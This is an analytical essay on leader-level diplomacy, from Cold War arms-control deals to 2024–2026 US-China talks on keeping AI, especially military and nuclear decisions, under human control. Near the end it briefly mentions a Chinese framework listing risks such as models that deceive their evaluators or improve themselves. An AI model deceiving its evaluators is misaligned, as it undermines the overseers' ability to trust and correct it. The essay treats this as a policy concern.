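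Reagan and Gorbachev left without an agreement because they disagreed over the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's programme to develop missile defences, some of them in space. In the last session, on 12 October, Reagan proposed that both countries promise not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years. During that time each could conduct any "research, development, and testing permitted by the ABM Treaty", according to the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986). Gorbachev wanted testing confined to laboratories. Christopher Klein, writing for History.com, quotes the view that the outcome depended on the word "laboratory".

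But there was a large disagreement behind the word. The Reagan administration had come to read the ABM Treaty as allowing it to test some new kinds of defence in space, and the Soviet government rejected that reading. If Gorbachev had accepted Reagan's sentence, the two governments would have left with opposite ideas of what it allowed. Savranskaya and Blanton (2006), in *The Reykjavik File*, conclude from the Soviet and American records that the deal needed "an exceptional level of trust", which neither side had yet developed.

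Reagan would have had trouble with his allies too. NATO governments relied on American nuclear weapons to balance larger Soviet conventional forces, and the encyclopedia entry *Reykjavik Summit* describes their dismay when they learned that he had proposed eliminating all nuclear weapons.

The two governments did later sign a smaller treaty, on intermediate-range missiles, which their delegates had been negotiating on and off since November 1981. At Reykjavik, Reagan and Gorbachev nearly agreed that neither side would keep any of these missiles in Europe, but Gorbachev had tied this to limits on missile defence, so it lapsed with the rest of the package. The meeting had shown both governments that agreement on these missiles was within reach, but they could not sign a treaty until Gorbachev dropped the link. He did so from Moscow on 28 February 1987, four and a half months after he and Reagan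 had last met, and they signed the treaty in Washington that December.

### The withdrawals of 1991

The fastest case involved almost no negotiation. George H.W. Bush wanted to move quickly after the failed coup against Gorbachev in August 1991. On 5 September he asked his National Security Council for a "handful" of proposals, according to *A World Transformed*, the memoir he wrote with his adviser Brent Scowcroft. Scowcroft suggested giving up all tactical (short-range battlefield and naval) nuclear weapons except those carried by aircraft. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *25 Years Ago Today a President Changed Nuclear Policy Forever* (2016) quotes Susan Koch, who worked on Bush's staff, as saying that very few people prepared the plan and that it took them three weeks.

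Bush telephoned Gorbachev on 27 September 1991 to warn him of the US nuclear withdrawals, then announced them on television. Gorbachev called back with his answer on 5 October, according to History News Network's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016). According to Green Left's *Is Bush a convert to disarmament?*, he said he would destroy nuclear artillery shells and tactical missiles, remove tactical weapons from ships and submarines, and take bombers and 503 long-range missiles off alert. The article, published in an Australian socialist weekly, is critical of Bush's offer and quotes a complaint that Washington was still trying to trade away the mainstays of the Soviet arsenal while keeping its own.

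This was close to the method Charles Osgood had recommended in 1962. Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* calls the measures "unilateral-reciprocal" and notes that the American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, though some of that reduction had other causes. Bush could be bold partly because he knew what Gorbachev wanted. His initiatives took up Soviet proposals from years earlier, according to the National Security Archive's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016). He also had a reason to hurry that Kennedy had lacked. American officials worried that the Kremlin might lose control of its arsenal, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* (2017).

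Neither leader needed a legislature to approve his announcement. Sokov and Potter (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, thought this advantage worth recalling when formal treaties faced resistance in Washington. But the pledges bind the two countries only politically, and neither side can verify them, as Corin points out in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*.

### Research on impressions and trust

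Jervis (2019), in *H-Diplo/ISSF Roundtable XI-4*, writes that every negotiator he had talked to stressed personal relations, while most academic theory ignored them. Several political scientists have since tried to explain what a leader could learn in a meeting but not from a letter.

In *The Personal Touch*, Todd Hall and Keren Yarhi-Milo argue that leaders rely heavily on their personal impressions of one another to judge sincerity, and treat those impressions as credible. The theory of costly signals implies that leaders should look at what the other side has given up or risked, but Hall and Yarhi-Milo argue that they also use these impressions. They draw on psychology, neuroscience and historical cases, including Neville Chamberlain's view of Adolf Hitler and Reagan's view of Gorbachev. Their claim is about what leaders believe, and such beliefs can be badly wrong, as Chamberlain's was.

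Marcus Holmes goes further in *Face-to-Face Diplomacy* (2018) and argues that the impressions often contain real information. He relies on research into the brain's mirroring system, which responds in similar ways when a person acts and when he watches someone else act. Holmes thinks this gives people some access to each other's intentions when they meet. His cases include German unification, the Camp David talks between Egypt and Israel, and Chamberlain's meetings with Hitler, for which he read Chamberlain's letters at the University of Birmingham. The book's index lists Chamberlain's "private intuitions" about Hitler separately from his public declarations, a sensible distinction given what Kennedy may have done with Reston. Holmes told William & Mary, his university, that clues to intentions can be quite accurate, but only "under certain conditions".

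Those conditions make the theory hard to apply to arms control. Mirroring experiments mostly concern simple movements and expressions, whereas Khrushchev and Kennedy talked through interpreters about seismology and the legal status of Berlin, and each was trying to control how he appeared. A leader may also be sincere but unable to deliver, and Kennedy could not have learned from Khrushchev's face what the Council of Ministers would accept.

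Nicholas Wheeler argues in *Trusting Enemies* that trust between leaders of hostile states grows through face-to-face meetings in which the two form a bond. Van de Wetering explains in a review of the book that the leaders first need what Wheeler calls a "security dilemma sensibility". This is roughly the ability to see that the other side may be arming out of fear, and that one's own weapons may be the reason.

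Wheeler compares three pairs of leaders. Reagan and Gorbachev bonded and helped to end the Cold War. Atal Bihari Vajpayee of India and Nawaz Sharif of Pakistan reduced tension between their countries in 1998 and 1999. Barack Obama and Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, exchanged messages in 2009 and 2010 without a breakthrough. Including a failure makes the comparison stronger, but Obama and Khamenei never met, so it cannot separate the effect of meeting from the effect of wanting to meet. The Indian case is also awkward because, within months of the two prime ministers' summit in Lahore, their armies were fighting at Kargil in Kashmir, after Pakistani forces had crossed the line dividing the region. Vajpayee needed to understand the Pakistani army as well as Sharif. Hosking (2019), in *Trusting enemies*, accepts much of Wheeler's argument but suggests other explanations for parts of these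 histories.

*Trust or verification?*, a chapter Wheeler wrote with Baker and Considine, examines the treaty that followed Reykjavik. Reagan liked to repeat the proverb "trust, but verify", and the treaty had far stricter inspections than any before it. Inspections reduce the need for trust but don't remove it, because a government still has to accept some vulnerability when it destroys its missiles.

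More recently, *Social bonding in diplomacy* (Holmes and Wheeler, 2019) tries to explain why only some leaders get on. It draws on the sociologist Randall Collins and looks at how the encounter goes rather than at the leaders' personalities. This would help most if an adviser could use it before a meeting. In practice, people usually judge a bond by what the leaders say afterwards, and leaders' accounts are unreliable. Donald Trump claimed "a very special bond" with Kim Jong Un after a few hours together in Singapore in June 2018, as Wheeler reported the following month in *Can Adversaries Become Friends?* Their next summit, in Hanoi, ended without an agreement on North Korea's nuclear weapons.

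### Research on back channels

Anthony Wanis-St. John's *Back-Channel Negotiation* (2006) defines a back channel as an officially sanctioned secret negotiation that runs alongside the acknowledged talks or replaces them. He has studied secret negotiation mainly through the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and for a later book he interviewed major negotiators and policymakers on both sides.

Wanis-St. John found that back channels can produce early breakthroughs but bring diminishing returns when leaders use them too often, according to the Program on Negotiation's *The Pros and Cons of Back-Channel Negotiations*. Secrecy lets leaders explore concessions without an immediate fight at home. But the people left out learn of the concessions later, have no stake in them and may feel deceived. According to the publisher's description of his book, these methods even inflamed the conflict and helped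 to sustain it. Interviews can show how a channel worked, but they are weaker evidence that it prolonged a conflict with many other causes.

Pruitt (2008), who discusses Northern Ireland and the Oslo talks, similarly concludes that agreements made mostly in secret can be too narrowly based or leave out major issues unless the leaders spend enough time building a broad coalition behind them. The SALT channel left out major issues. Its narrow base was less damaging because Nixon won the support of Congress in 1972.

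### The problem of comparing meetings

Leaders choose when to meet, which makes it hard to measure what meetings achieve. In 1960 the State Department's planning staff opposed another summit except where "urgency or probability of agreement were very great". Kennedy took a similar position with Macmillan in April 1963. If leaders follow this advice, agreements will often come after their meetings even when the meetings did not help produce them.

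In a hypothetical set of 20 negotiations, ten have an 80 percent chance of success and ten have a 20 percent chance, whether or not the leaders meet. The leaders meet in eight of the promising negotiations and two of the others. On average, 6.8 of the ten negotiations with a meeting will succeed (8 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2), compared with 3.2 of the ten without one. A researcher who compared only these totals would conclude that meetings double the chance of an agreement, even though they have no effect in this example.

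The bias can also run the other way, because leaders who take only the hardest problems will have a poor record even if they help. Macmillan thought leaders should step in when their officials were stuck, and Nixon used Kissinger's channel for that purpose. To correct for either bias, a researcher would need to know how likely agreement looked just before each contact. Archives sometimes contain this information for the famous cases, but back channels that failed quietly may never come to light.

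### What the agreements had in common

Each agreement followed a decision to drop a condition. Khrushchev stopped demanding a pause in underground tests. In 1971 Moscow gave up the idea of limiting only defences, and in 1987 Gorbachev stopped tying the intermediate-range missiles to the American missile defence programme. Bush and Gorbachev both did without verification in 1991, although American presidents had insisted on it since Eisenhower. Neither leader came to Vienna intending to drop a condition. By the last afternoon in Reykjavik, Reagan and Gorbachev had both conceded a great deal, but neither would give way on testing in space. Direct contact seems to speed up agreement once a leader is ready to drop a condition, but there is less evidence that it makes him ready.

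The treaties also depended on years of work by officials. Harriman had the 1962 draft, the SALT delegations had been negotiating for fourteen months when Kissinger made his offer, and talks on intermediate-range missiles were almost five years old at the time of Reykjavik. The 1991 withdrawals needed less preparation because they required no joint text.

The number of other people who had to agree also mattered. Bush and Gorbachev could each give orders to their own forces, and they finished in a month. Kissinger had to consider Congress even when deciding how to count old submarines, and Reagan at Reykjavik offered to give up weapons on which a whole alliance depended. The 1991 method was fastest because it required so little of anyone else, including the other side's inspectors, but thirty-five years later neither Washington nor Moscow has the right to count the other's tactical weapons.

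## American and Chinese presidents on human control of weapons, 2023 to 2026

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023 and agreed that their officials should talk about the risks of AI. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Peru, they agreed in a one-sentence statement that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first time the two countries' leaders had jointly endorsed human control, the principle that a person, not an AI system, makes a given military decision.

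Donald Trump, who succeeded Biden in January 2025, met Xi three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. The Chinese government has not confirmed everything that Trump and his Treasury Secretary announced after the third meeting, in Shenzhen in November.

### From Woodside to Lima

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to carry out the Woodside decision. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese delegation. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement.

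The two governments cooperated more easily at the United Nations, where each co-sponsored the other's General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024. Both resolutions left out military uses. But that July China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States because of American weapons sales to Taiwan, and in September it declined to endorse a document on military AI from a conference in Seoul.

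Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had meanwhile kept up talks with Wang Yi, China's foreign minister. They met in Bangkok in January 2024, and Sullivan spent three days in Beijing at the end of August, where he also met Xi. Both governments announced these meetings, so they were less secret than Kissinger's with Dobrynin. The nuclear sentence may well have come out of these talks, since Sullivan and Wang, unlike the Geneva delegates, could discuss Taiwan, trade and weapons together. But neither government has published a record of the drafting.

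Sullivan said little about China's position when he briefed reporters in Lima. According to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), a reporter suggested that the two sides had obviously negotiated the statement beforehand and asked whether the Chinese position had changed. Sullivan answered that they had not had this agreement at Woodside and now they did, and he left the reporters to "fill in the gaps". When another reporter pointed out that China had refused to sign the Seoul document only weeks earlier, Sullivan said he could not speak for Beijing's decision-making.

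So in Lima, Biden and Xi probably approved a text that their officials had already settled. They had little time to do more, because their meeting lasted 90 minutes, according to MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step* (2024), and also covered Taiwan, North Korean troops in Russia, the drug trade and American export controls. The summit may have helped mainly by giving the officials a deadline. It was Biden's last meeting with Xi as president, so the Americans could not put the sentence off until a later meeting.

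### What the Lima sentence covers

In its published summary of the Lima meeting, the White House wrote that Biden and Xi had both affirmed a need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". That sentence does not mention AI, so a reader has to infer the connection from the sentences around it. The one before is about AI safety in general, and the one after is about developing military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese government included the same principle in its own account, so both sides had put it in writing.

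Sullivan told reporters that the readout would state the point as an agreement. The published wording is a little weaker, because affirming the need to "maintain" human control implies that the leaders already practice it. Biden promised nothing new, since the United States had declared in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review that a person would stay "in the loop" on any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never made such a statement before, according to MPR News.

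Neither government defined human control. Software could detect an incoming attack, work out the possible responses and recommend one, leaving a leader a few minutes to approve it. A person would still have made the decision, though perhaps without time to question the advice. The sentence also leaves unclear whether the decision to use a weapon includes choosing its target, or authorizing a commander in advance to fire under certain conditions.

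The statement has no legal force either. Nobody signed it, and no legislature considered it. Sullivan replied "No, obviously not" when a reporter asked whether Trump's team had given any assurance that it would carry out the agreement.

There is also no arrangement for checking compliance, and it is hard to see how one would work. In 1963 the United States could collect debris from a Soviet atmospheric test outside Soviet territory. Software in a Chinese command post leaves no trace outside China for American instruments to detect, and the same is true of American software and Chinese instruments.

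Agreeing to the sentence required little of either government, so it was weak evidence of their intentions. Sullivan said he saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand nuclear weapons to AI, and a government that secretly planned to do so could have affirmed the principle just as easily.

Sullivan defended the statement on different grounds. He thought the long-term danger was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI had been unable to agree on almost anything in either field, and he believed they had to start with something simple. He also distinguished arms control, which concerns how many weapons a country has and where it puts them, from risk reduction, which aims to avoid mistakes and miscalculation. He counted the Lima sentence as risk reduction and said he was not predicting further steps. This is a reasonable defence of a first step, but it makes Lima's value depend on what the next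 administration did.

### From Lima to Beijing

The next administration did nothing with it for over a year. The Geneva talks had no second round under Biden, and Trump did not revive them in 2025. He and Xi spent most of that year on a trade war, which they eased when they met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. They discussed trade, Taiwan and Ukraine by telephone in late November, according to Michigan Public's *Trump and China's leader Xi Jinping hold a call and discuss trade* (2025). By September 2026 the Geneva meeting was so little remembered that Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that the two countries had "just held their first AI dialogue".

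AI came up again when the presidents met in Beijing in May 2026. On the flight home on 15 May, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails", according to *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails with Xi* (2026), QOSHE's copy of an article from The Hill. When the reporters asked what kind, he said he meant the ones "that we talk about all the time". The Next Web interpreted his comments as a procedural signal more than a policy announcement.

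The two governments had more concrete things to argue about that month than AI guardrails, which nobody had yet defined. Trump and Xi also discussed sales of chips made by Nvidia, the leading American supplier of processors for AI. The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026) describes American complaints that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax were wrongfully exploiting American models to build cheaper products with fewer safeguards. In late April, Beijing had ordered Meta to undo its US$2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up. These disputes involved money and named companies, so officials on both sides had clear positions to defend.

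### The September summit in Washington

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, did most of the visible American preparation for the next meeting. On 20 September he and Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) describes these as economic and trade talks and adds in a single sentence at the end that the two teams also discussed AI. Bessent concentrated on setting up a channel for the two governments to tell each other about serious AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

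On the morning of 24 September, before his main talks with Xi, Trump lowered expectations. In a post reproduced in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), he wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that China did too. He misstated China's position, or at least simplified it. At the White House that day, Xi called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

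The presidents nevertheless agreed to two new arrangements, which the White House announced late on 25 September in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The first is a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue about the technology's risks and benefits, which would next meet by November. The second is a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

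Super intelligence, or SI, is the Trump administration's official term for artificial intelligence. Researchers usually use the term for a hypothetical system far more capable than any person, but Trump uses it for all AI because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake.

The Chinese government published its own one-page summary the next day. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the summary included the same two arrangements, with the dialogue scheduled for November. It also mentioned a memorandum on preventing military crises that the two governments had agreed to sign. A few days later, China called the dialogue an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026).

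On AI, the two September readouts differ mainly in what they call the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but Chinese state media were still writing "artificial intelligence" in November.

Berkowitz points out that the two governments did not say how serious an event had to be before one of them used the incident channel, or what each would then tell the other. This could matter if an AI agent from one country broke into a company's network in the other. The first country's government might regard the break-in as a police matter, while the second country's government might expect a warning within hours.

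Trump was also reluctant to share information. As Xi left, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that it led China by at least a year. "I'm not looking to open it up," he added. That position is compatible with an emergency channel, which governments use only when something has gone wrong, but harder to reconcile with a regular exchange about how each country tests its models.

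These results came 19 weeks after Trump first mentioned guardrails, a much shorter gap than the one between Woodside and the Lima sentence. They were also easier to agree on, since neither government accepted any limit on what it could build or deploy. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told CBS News that the leaders' personal diplomacy mattered. He took the emphasis on working-level and military contacts as an effort to make the improvement last.

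### Bessent as envoy

On 10 November, Bessent explained the purpose of the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said he had begun the work at Trump's direction. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he wanted to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. He also expected the governments to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. He warned that American and Chinese interests would not always coincide.

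Bessent also hoped to exchange methods "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Xi had been saying something similar since September. Nine days later, according to Bessent's later account, the two presidents agreed on human involvement in military decisions. Whether or not they did, Bessent had started using language similar to Xi's before they met.

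Like Harriman in 1963, Bessent negotiated in the president's name and had direct access to him. But Harriman went to Moscow for one treaty and could set most other subjects aside. Bessent was also responsible for the trade talks, so he had to divide his time between AI and tariffs, farm purchases and rare earths. He has no authority over the armed forces, and neither government has announced a role for its defence ministry in the AI dialogue. The Treasury Secretary and a Chinese vice-premier for economic affairs can arrange an exchange about testing commercial models, but they are much less able to decide what a military commander may leave to a machine.

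Bessent also disagreed with Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, about selling American chips to China. Lutnick favoured the sales, while Bessent took a harder line, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Trump had acknowledged both views. The Chinese government was therefore discussing AI safety with one of the cabinet members less willing to sell it chips, the technology it most wanted to buy.

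### What the two sides said about Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the meeting lasted an hour and that Xi had welcomed Trump at the airport the day before, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that an unplanned lunch followed, which kept the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, waiting for a session of all three leaders.

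The Chinese readout, published by the state news agency Xinhua as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI. In it, Xi says that the two countries should coordinate against the technology's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xinhua attributes this statement to Xi alone, whereas it writes that "the two sides agreed" to develop what Xi calls a relationship of strategic stability. The readout therefore records human control as a Chinese proposal, and it does not mention military decisions.

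Bessent gave a different account to CNBC the next day. As quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He counted the agreement among the trip's main achievements.

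These three versions differ in scope. The first covers every military decision involving AI, down to a drone's choice of target. The third applies only to the start of a major operation, so drones could choose their own targets once a person had launched the operation.

| Occasion | Speaker | Subject | Role for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi, in the White House readout | Decisions to use nuclear weapons | "human control" |
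| New York, 10 November 2026 | Bessent, in his speech | AI in general | "human judgment firmly in command" |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Xi, in Xinhua's readout | AI in general | AI "always remains under human control" |
| CNBC, 20 November 2026 | Bessent, describing both presidents' views | Military decisions, or only major operations | humans "involved" |

What Bessent described is much broader than Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons. It also requires less of people, because an officer who approves a plan written by software is involved in the decision even if he has no time to read the plan properly.

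Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that the Chinese military wants AI partly so that it can decide faster than its opponents. He warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on AI recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with people. He added that there were still few detailed scenarios of how an AI error might start or prolong a war. Without them, negotiators would have trouble choosing which decisions to reserve for people.

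VOA also reports that no written statement released after the talks mentions the understanding. The US government had not published any readout by 20 November, when Bessent spoke. His account may still be accurate. He was at Trump's side when the meeting opened, and Xi had little reason to object to a loose version of a principle he had already accepted for nuclear weapons in Lima. But Bessent had an interest in showing results from the trip, and nobody outside the room knows what Xi said in reply. The 1962 quarrel over how many inspections Arthur Dean had offered began with a similar conversation, which two governments remembered differently.

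### Trump's "joint guardrails"

Trump said separately, at a press conference in Washington on 20 November, that the technology might be "too super" and that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ called this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China win the AI race. Trump did not say what the guardrails would contain, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply in the two countries.

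Trump had said something similar to NBC. HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*, which credits Reuters, reports that he told the network that he and Xi both thought some guardrails would be a good thing, at least on a minimal basis. When the interviewer asked what a minimal basis meant, Trump said they had not gone into definitions. Reports of an agreement on "minimum guardrails" thus go back to Trump, and by his account the two leaders had not agreed on what the phrase meant.

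Officials probably did not have a text ready that Trump failed to describe. Aides usually work for months before a summit to secure commitments that the leaders can announce, but MTPR's *Trump holds press conference after meeting with Xi and Putin* (2026) reported that securing such commitments did not seem to be a main aim of the visit. Suzanne Maloney of the Brookings Institution told the station that Trump wanted the display of great-power friendship after a bruising election. The session with Putin produced only an agreement to keep discussing ways to reduce nuclear risks.

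Trump changed his public position in eight weeks, from leaving AI exactly where it was to promising joint action. His talks with Xi may have contributed, but he also had reasons at home. His party had lost heavily in the midterm elections, and voters from both parties had opposed unlimited construction of data centres. He had also replaced the White House cyber director after a growing number of technical outages. Like Khrushchev in the summer of 1963, he became more willing to agree when he had several motives to do so, and his contacts with the other side were only one of them.

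### The chip rule and "globalist regulation"

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced AI chips. Chinese companies that cannot buy these chips can sometimes rent computing power from data centres abroad that have them. The new rules also restrict this remote access, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The departments run by Bessent and Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, had helped draft the measures. Both men sat beside Trump when he told Xi that they had "a very special relationship".

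Bessent saw no conflict between the two policies. He told CNBC that the understanding on military decisions had nothing to do with competition, and that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. Trump said the same day that he wanted to sell China only older chips and would not mind if it got none. The most capable chip China could buy under licence was still Nvidia's second-tier H200.

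The two policies can exist side by side, as they did in 2024. Xi spent much of his opening statement in Lima attacking American export controls, then joined Biden in affirming human control over nuclear weapons. But American companies will lose business because of the Commerce Department's written chip rule, while the understanding on military AI is unwritten and has not yet required either government to give anything up. A Chinese official trying to judge American intentions would therefore have good reason to pay more attention to the rule.

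Zhu Feng, who heads the School of International Studies at Nanjing University, called Shenzhen the friendliest of the year's meetings between Trump and Xi. He also thought summits were unlikely to change the relationship in substance, because the United States had already chosen to compete. Some Chinese officials may value Trump's goodwill for the narrower purpose of limiting export controls. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, described him as Xi's best option for stopping a spiral of further controls.

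Trump's statements about regulation that week were hard to reconcile. VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. He warned in Shenzhen that rules could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But he also told the Asia-Pacific leaders there that AI was almost completely good but had "some bad elements", and that "we have to watch it".

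These remarks may be consistent if Trump is rejecting rules made by an international body while accepting an arrangement between two presidents, which would explain his phrase "the two of us". However, a promise to oppose anything that might control the technology would also exclude most guardrails worth having. Until officials produce a text, his statements support either reading.

### The dialogue, the channel and Miami

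It is unclear whether the Super Intelligence Dialogue has met. In September, the White House referred to a "next" meeting by November, so it evidently counted the New York talks of 20 September as the first session, although the dialogue had no name then. Bessent expected the Shenzhen summit to advance the dialogue. Xinhua's readout does not mention a session, and neither government appears to have announced a separate one in November. The presidents' conversation may have served as the promised exchange, or the officials may have missed the deadline.

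The incident channel was still unfinished on 10 November, when Bessent described it as something the two governments had agreed to establish. There has been no public sign since that it is working. The delay is not yet long, since the 1963 hotline took ten weeks to open after the delegates signed its memorandum. But that memorandum specified the equipment and the routes, and nobody has published anything comparable for the AI channel.

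Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in December, which Trump is hosting in Miami. Neither government has published an agenda for AI there. The trade truce between the two countries expires on 10 January 2027, and Beijing's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States is due to end in late November. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects the Democrats in the new Congress to press for stricter chip controls from January. Bessent and He Lifeng therefore face several urgent economic questions in the same few weeks that they would have to turn "joint guardrails" into a text.

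## Whether personal diplomacy could speed an AI agreement

Kennedy and Khrushchev met only once, in Vienna, two years before the test ban. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and expect to meet again in December. In November 2025, Bessent said that four meetings in a year would give the relationship "great stability" (Gandhi, 2025, *Trump may visit China in November 2026 to attend Apec Summit*). The two presidents therefore have plenty of contact, but the Harriman mission also depended on a draft treaty, a way to detect cheating and a small number of veto holders, which are harder to arrange than a summit.

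### What Washington and Beijing already have

Bessent and He Lifeng come closest to a private channel. In 2025 Bessent held talks in Geneva, London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur, often with He, mainly to calm the trade war. If Trump and Xi have exchanged private letters about AI, neither government has said so. They could start such a correspondence within days, but the Chinese side would still have to work out who speaks for Trump. The economist Guo Shan says in *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, an analysis of the Shenzhen summit by the Singapore broadcaster CNA, that Beijing sees an internal fight in Washington and doesn't know whom it can talk to.

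American and Chinese experts at think tanks and universities also meet unofficially, and NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) describes a network of these meetings. R. David Edelman, interviewed for Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), had taken part in one such dialogue for seven years. These dialogues resemble the Pugwash conferences and carry the same risk that a listener will mistake a scientist's remark for an official offer.

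Trump and Xi have both sent public signals, but neither has made a pledge. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). In September Xi said that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control, but he named nothing that China would refrain from doing. Kennedy gave up little with his promise of June 1963, but it named a specific act, and Khrushchev could have seen him break it. Either president could make a comparable promise about his own armed forces in an afternoon, such as publicly forbidding any automated system to issue a launch order, but the other could not see whether he kept it.

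Bessent has Trump's trust, as Harriman had Kennedy's. But Bessent lacks a mandate that covers the military and a team like Harriman's, which wrote treaty language in Moscow. Trump could supply both quickly by adding a senior defence official, a few lawyers and some engineers to the delegation. The talks would then need a Chinese counterpart with military authority, which He Lifeng does not have.

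The two governments have agreed on a text about nuclear weapons, the Lima sentence, but not on one limiting AI models. In Beijing in May, Trump and Xi agreed to build a relationship of "strategic stability". According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, their governments define that phrase differently, and the new bilateral boards on trade and investment leave AI and advanced chips "outside the room". Leaders can order officials to write definitions by a deadline, but writing them requires people who know the technology.

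Verification is the largest difference from 1963, because AI has no equivalent of the fallout that revealed atmospheric nuclear tests. A satellite can find a large data centre but cannot show what its computers are doing, and a meeting between leaders cannot change that.

The number of veto holders depends on the proposal. Trump could issue a declaration about his own nuclear forces without Congress, although he would be wise to consult his commanders. Xi chairs the commission that controls the Chinese armed forces, so he probably has fewer open opponents to persuade than Khrushchev had. But a limit on AI development would need the cooperation of Congress, several departments and some of the world's richest companies. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, which Guo thinks has made Trump less able to deliver what he promises.

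### Binding the companies

In 1963 the three governments owned the bombs and the test sites, so they could comply by giving orders to their own employees. Most of the leading AI models, however, come from private companies. These companies did not take part in the talks between Bessent and He, and neither president can bind them just by signing a declaration.

Some of these companies have asked for restraint. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI also cut back his company's development that month and wrote that no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness. Both can act without a treaty. But Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, and Trump had urged American companies not to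 slow down, as Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports. A company that pauses alone risks losing customers to its competitors.

In a passage quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic says a lasting pause would require several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. Each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped.

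The Chinese government has some of the legal powers this would require. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed for The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, says Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms of companies that offer generative AI to the public. A newer Chinese framework lists some of the dangers that worry American researchers, including models that deceive their evaluators or improve themselves, but it is non-binding guidance. The binding rules apply to public services, so they might not cover a model that a company trained and kept for its own use.

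Amodei has proposed placing independent evaluators inside laboratories, with access to models during training. Zhao points out that no current American regulation requires this. Chinese rules do not give outside evaluators such a role either. An agreement on training would therefore require both governments to change their domestic rules, and each would want to see the other do so.

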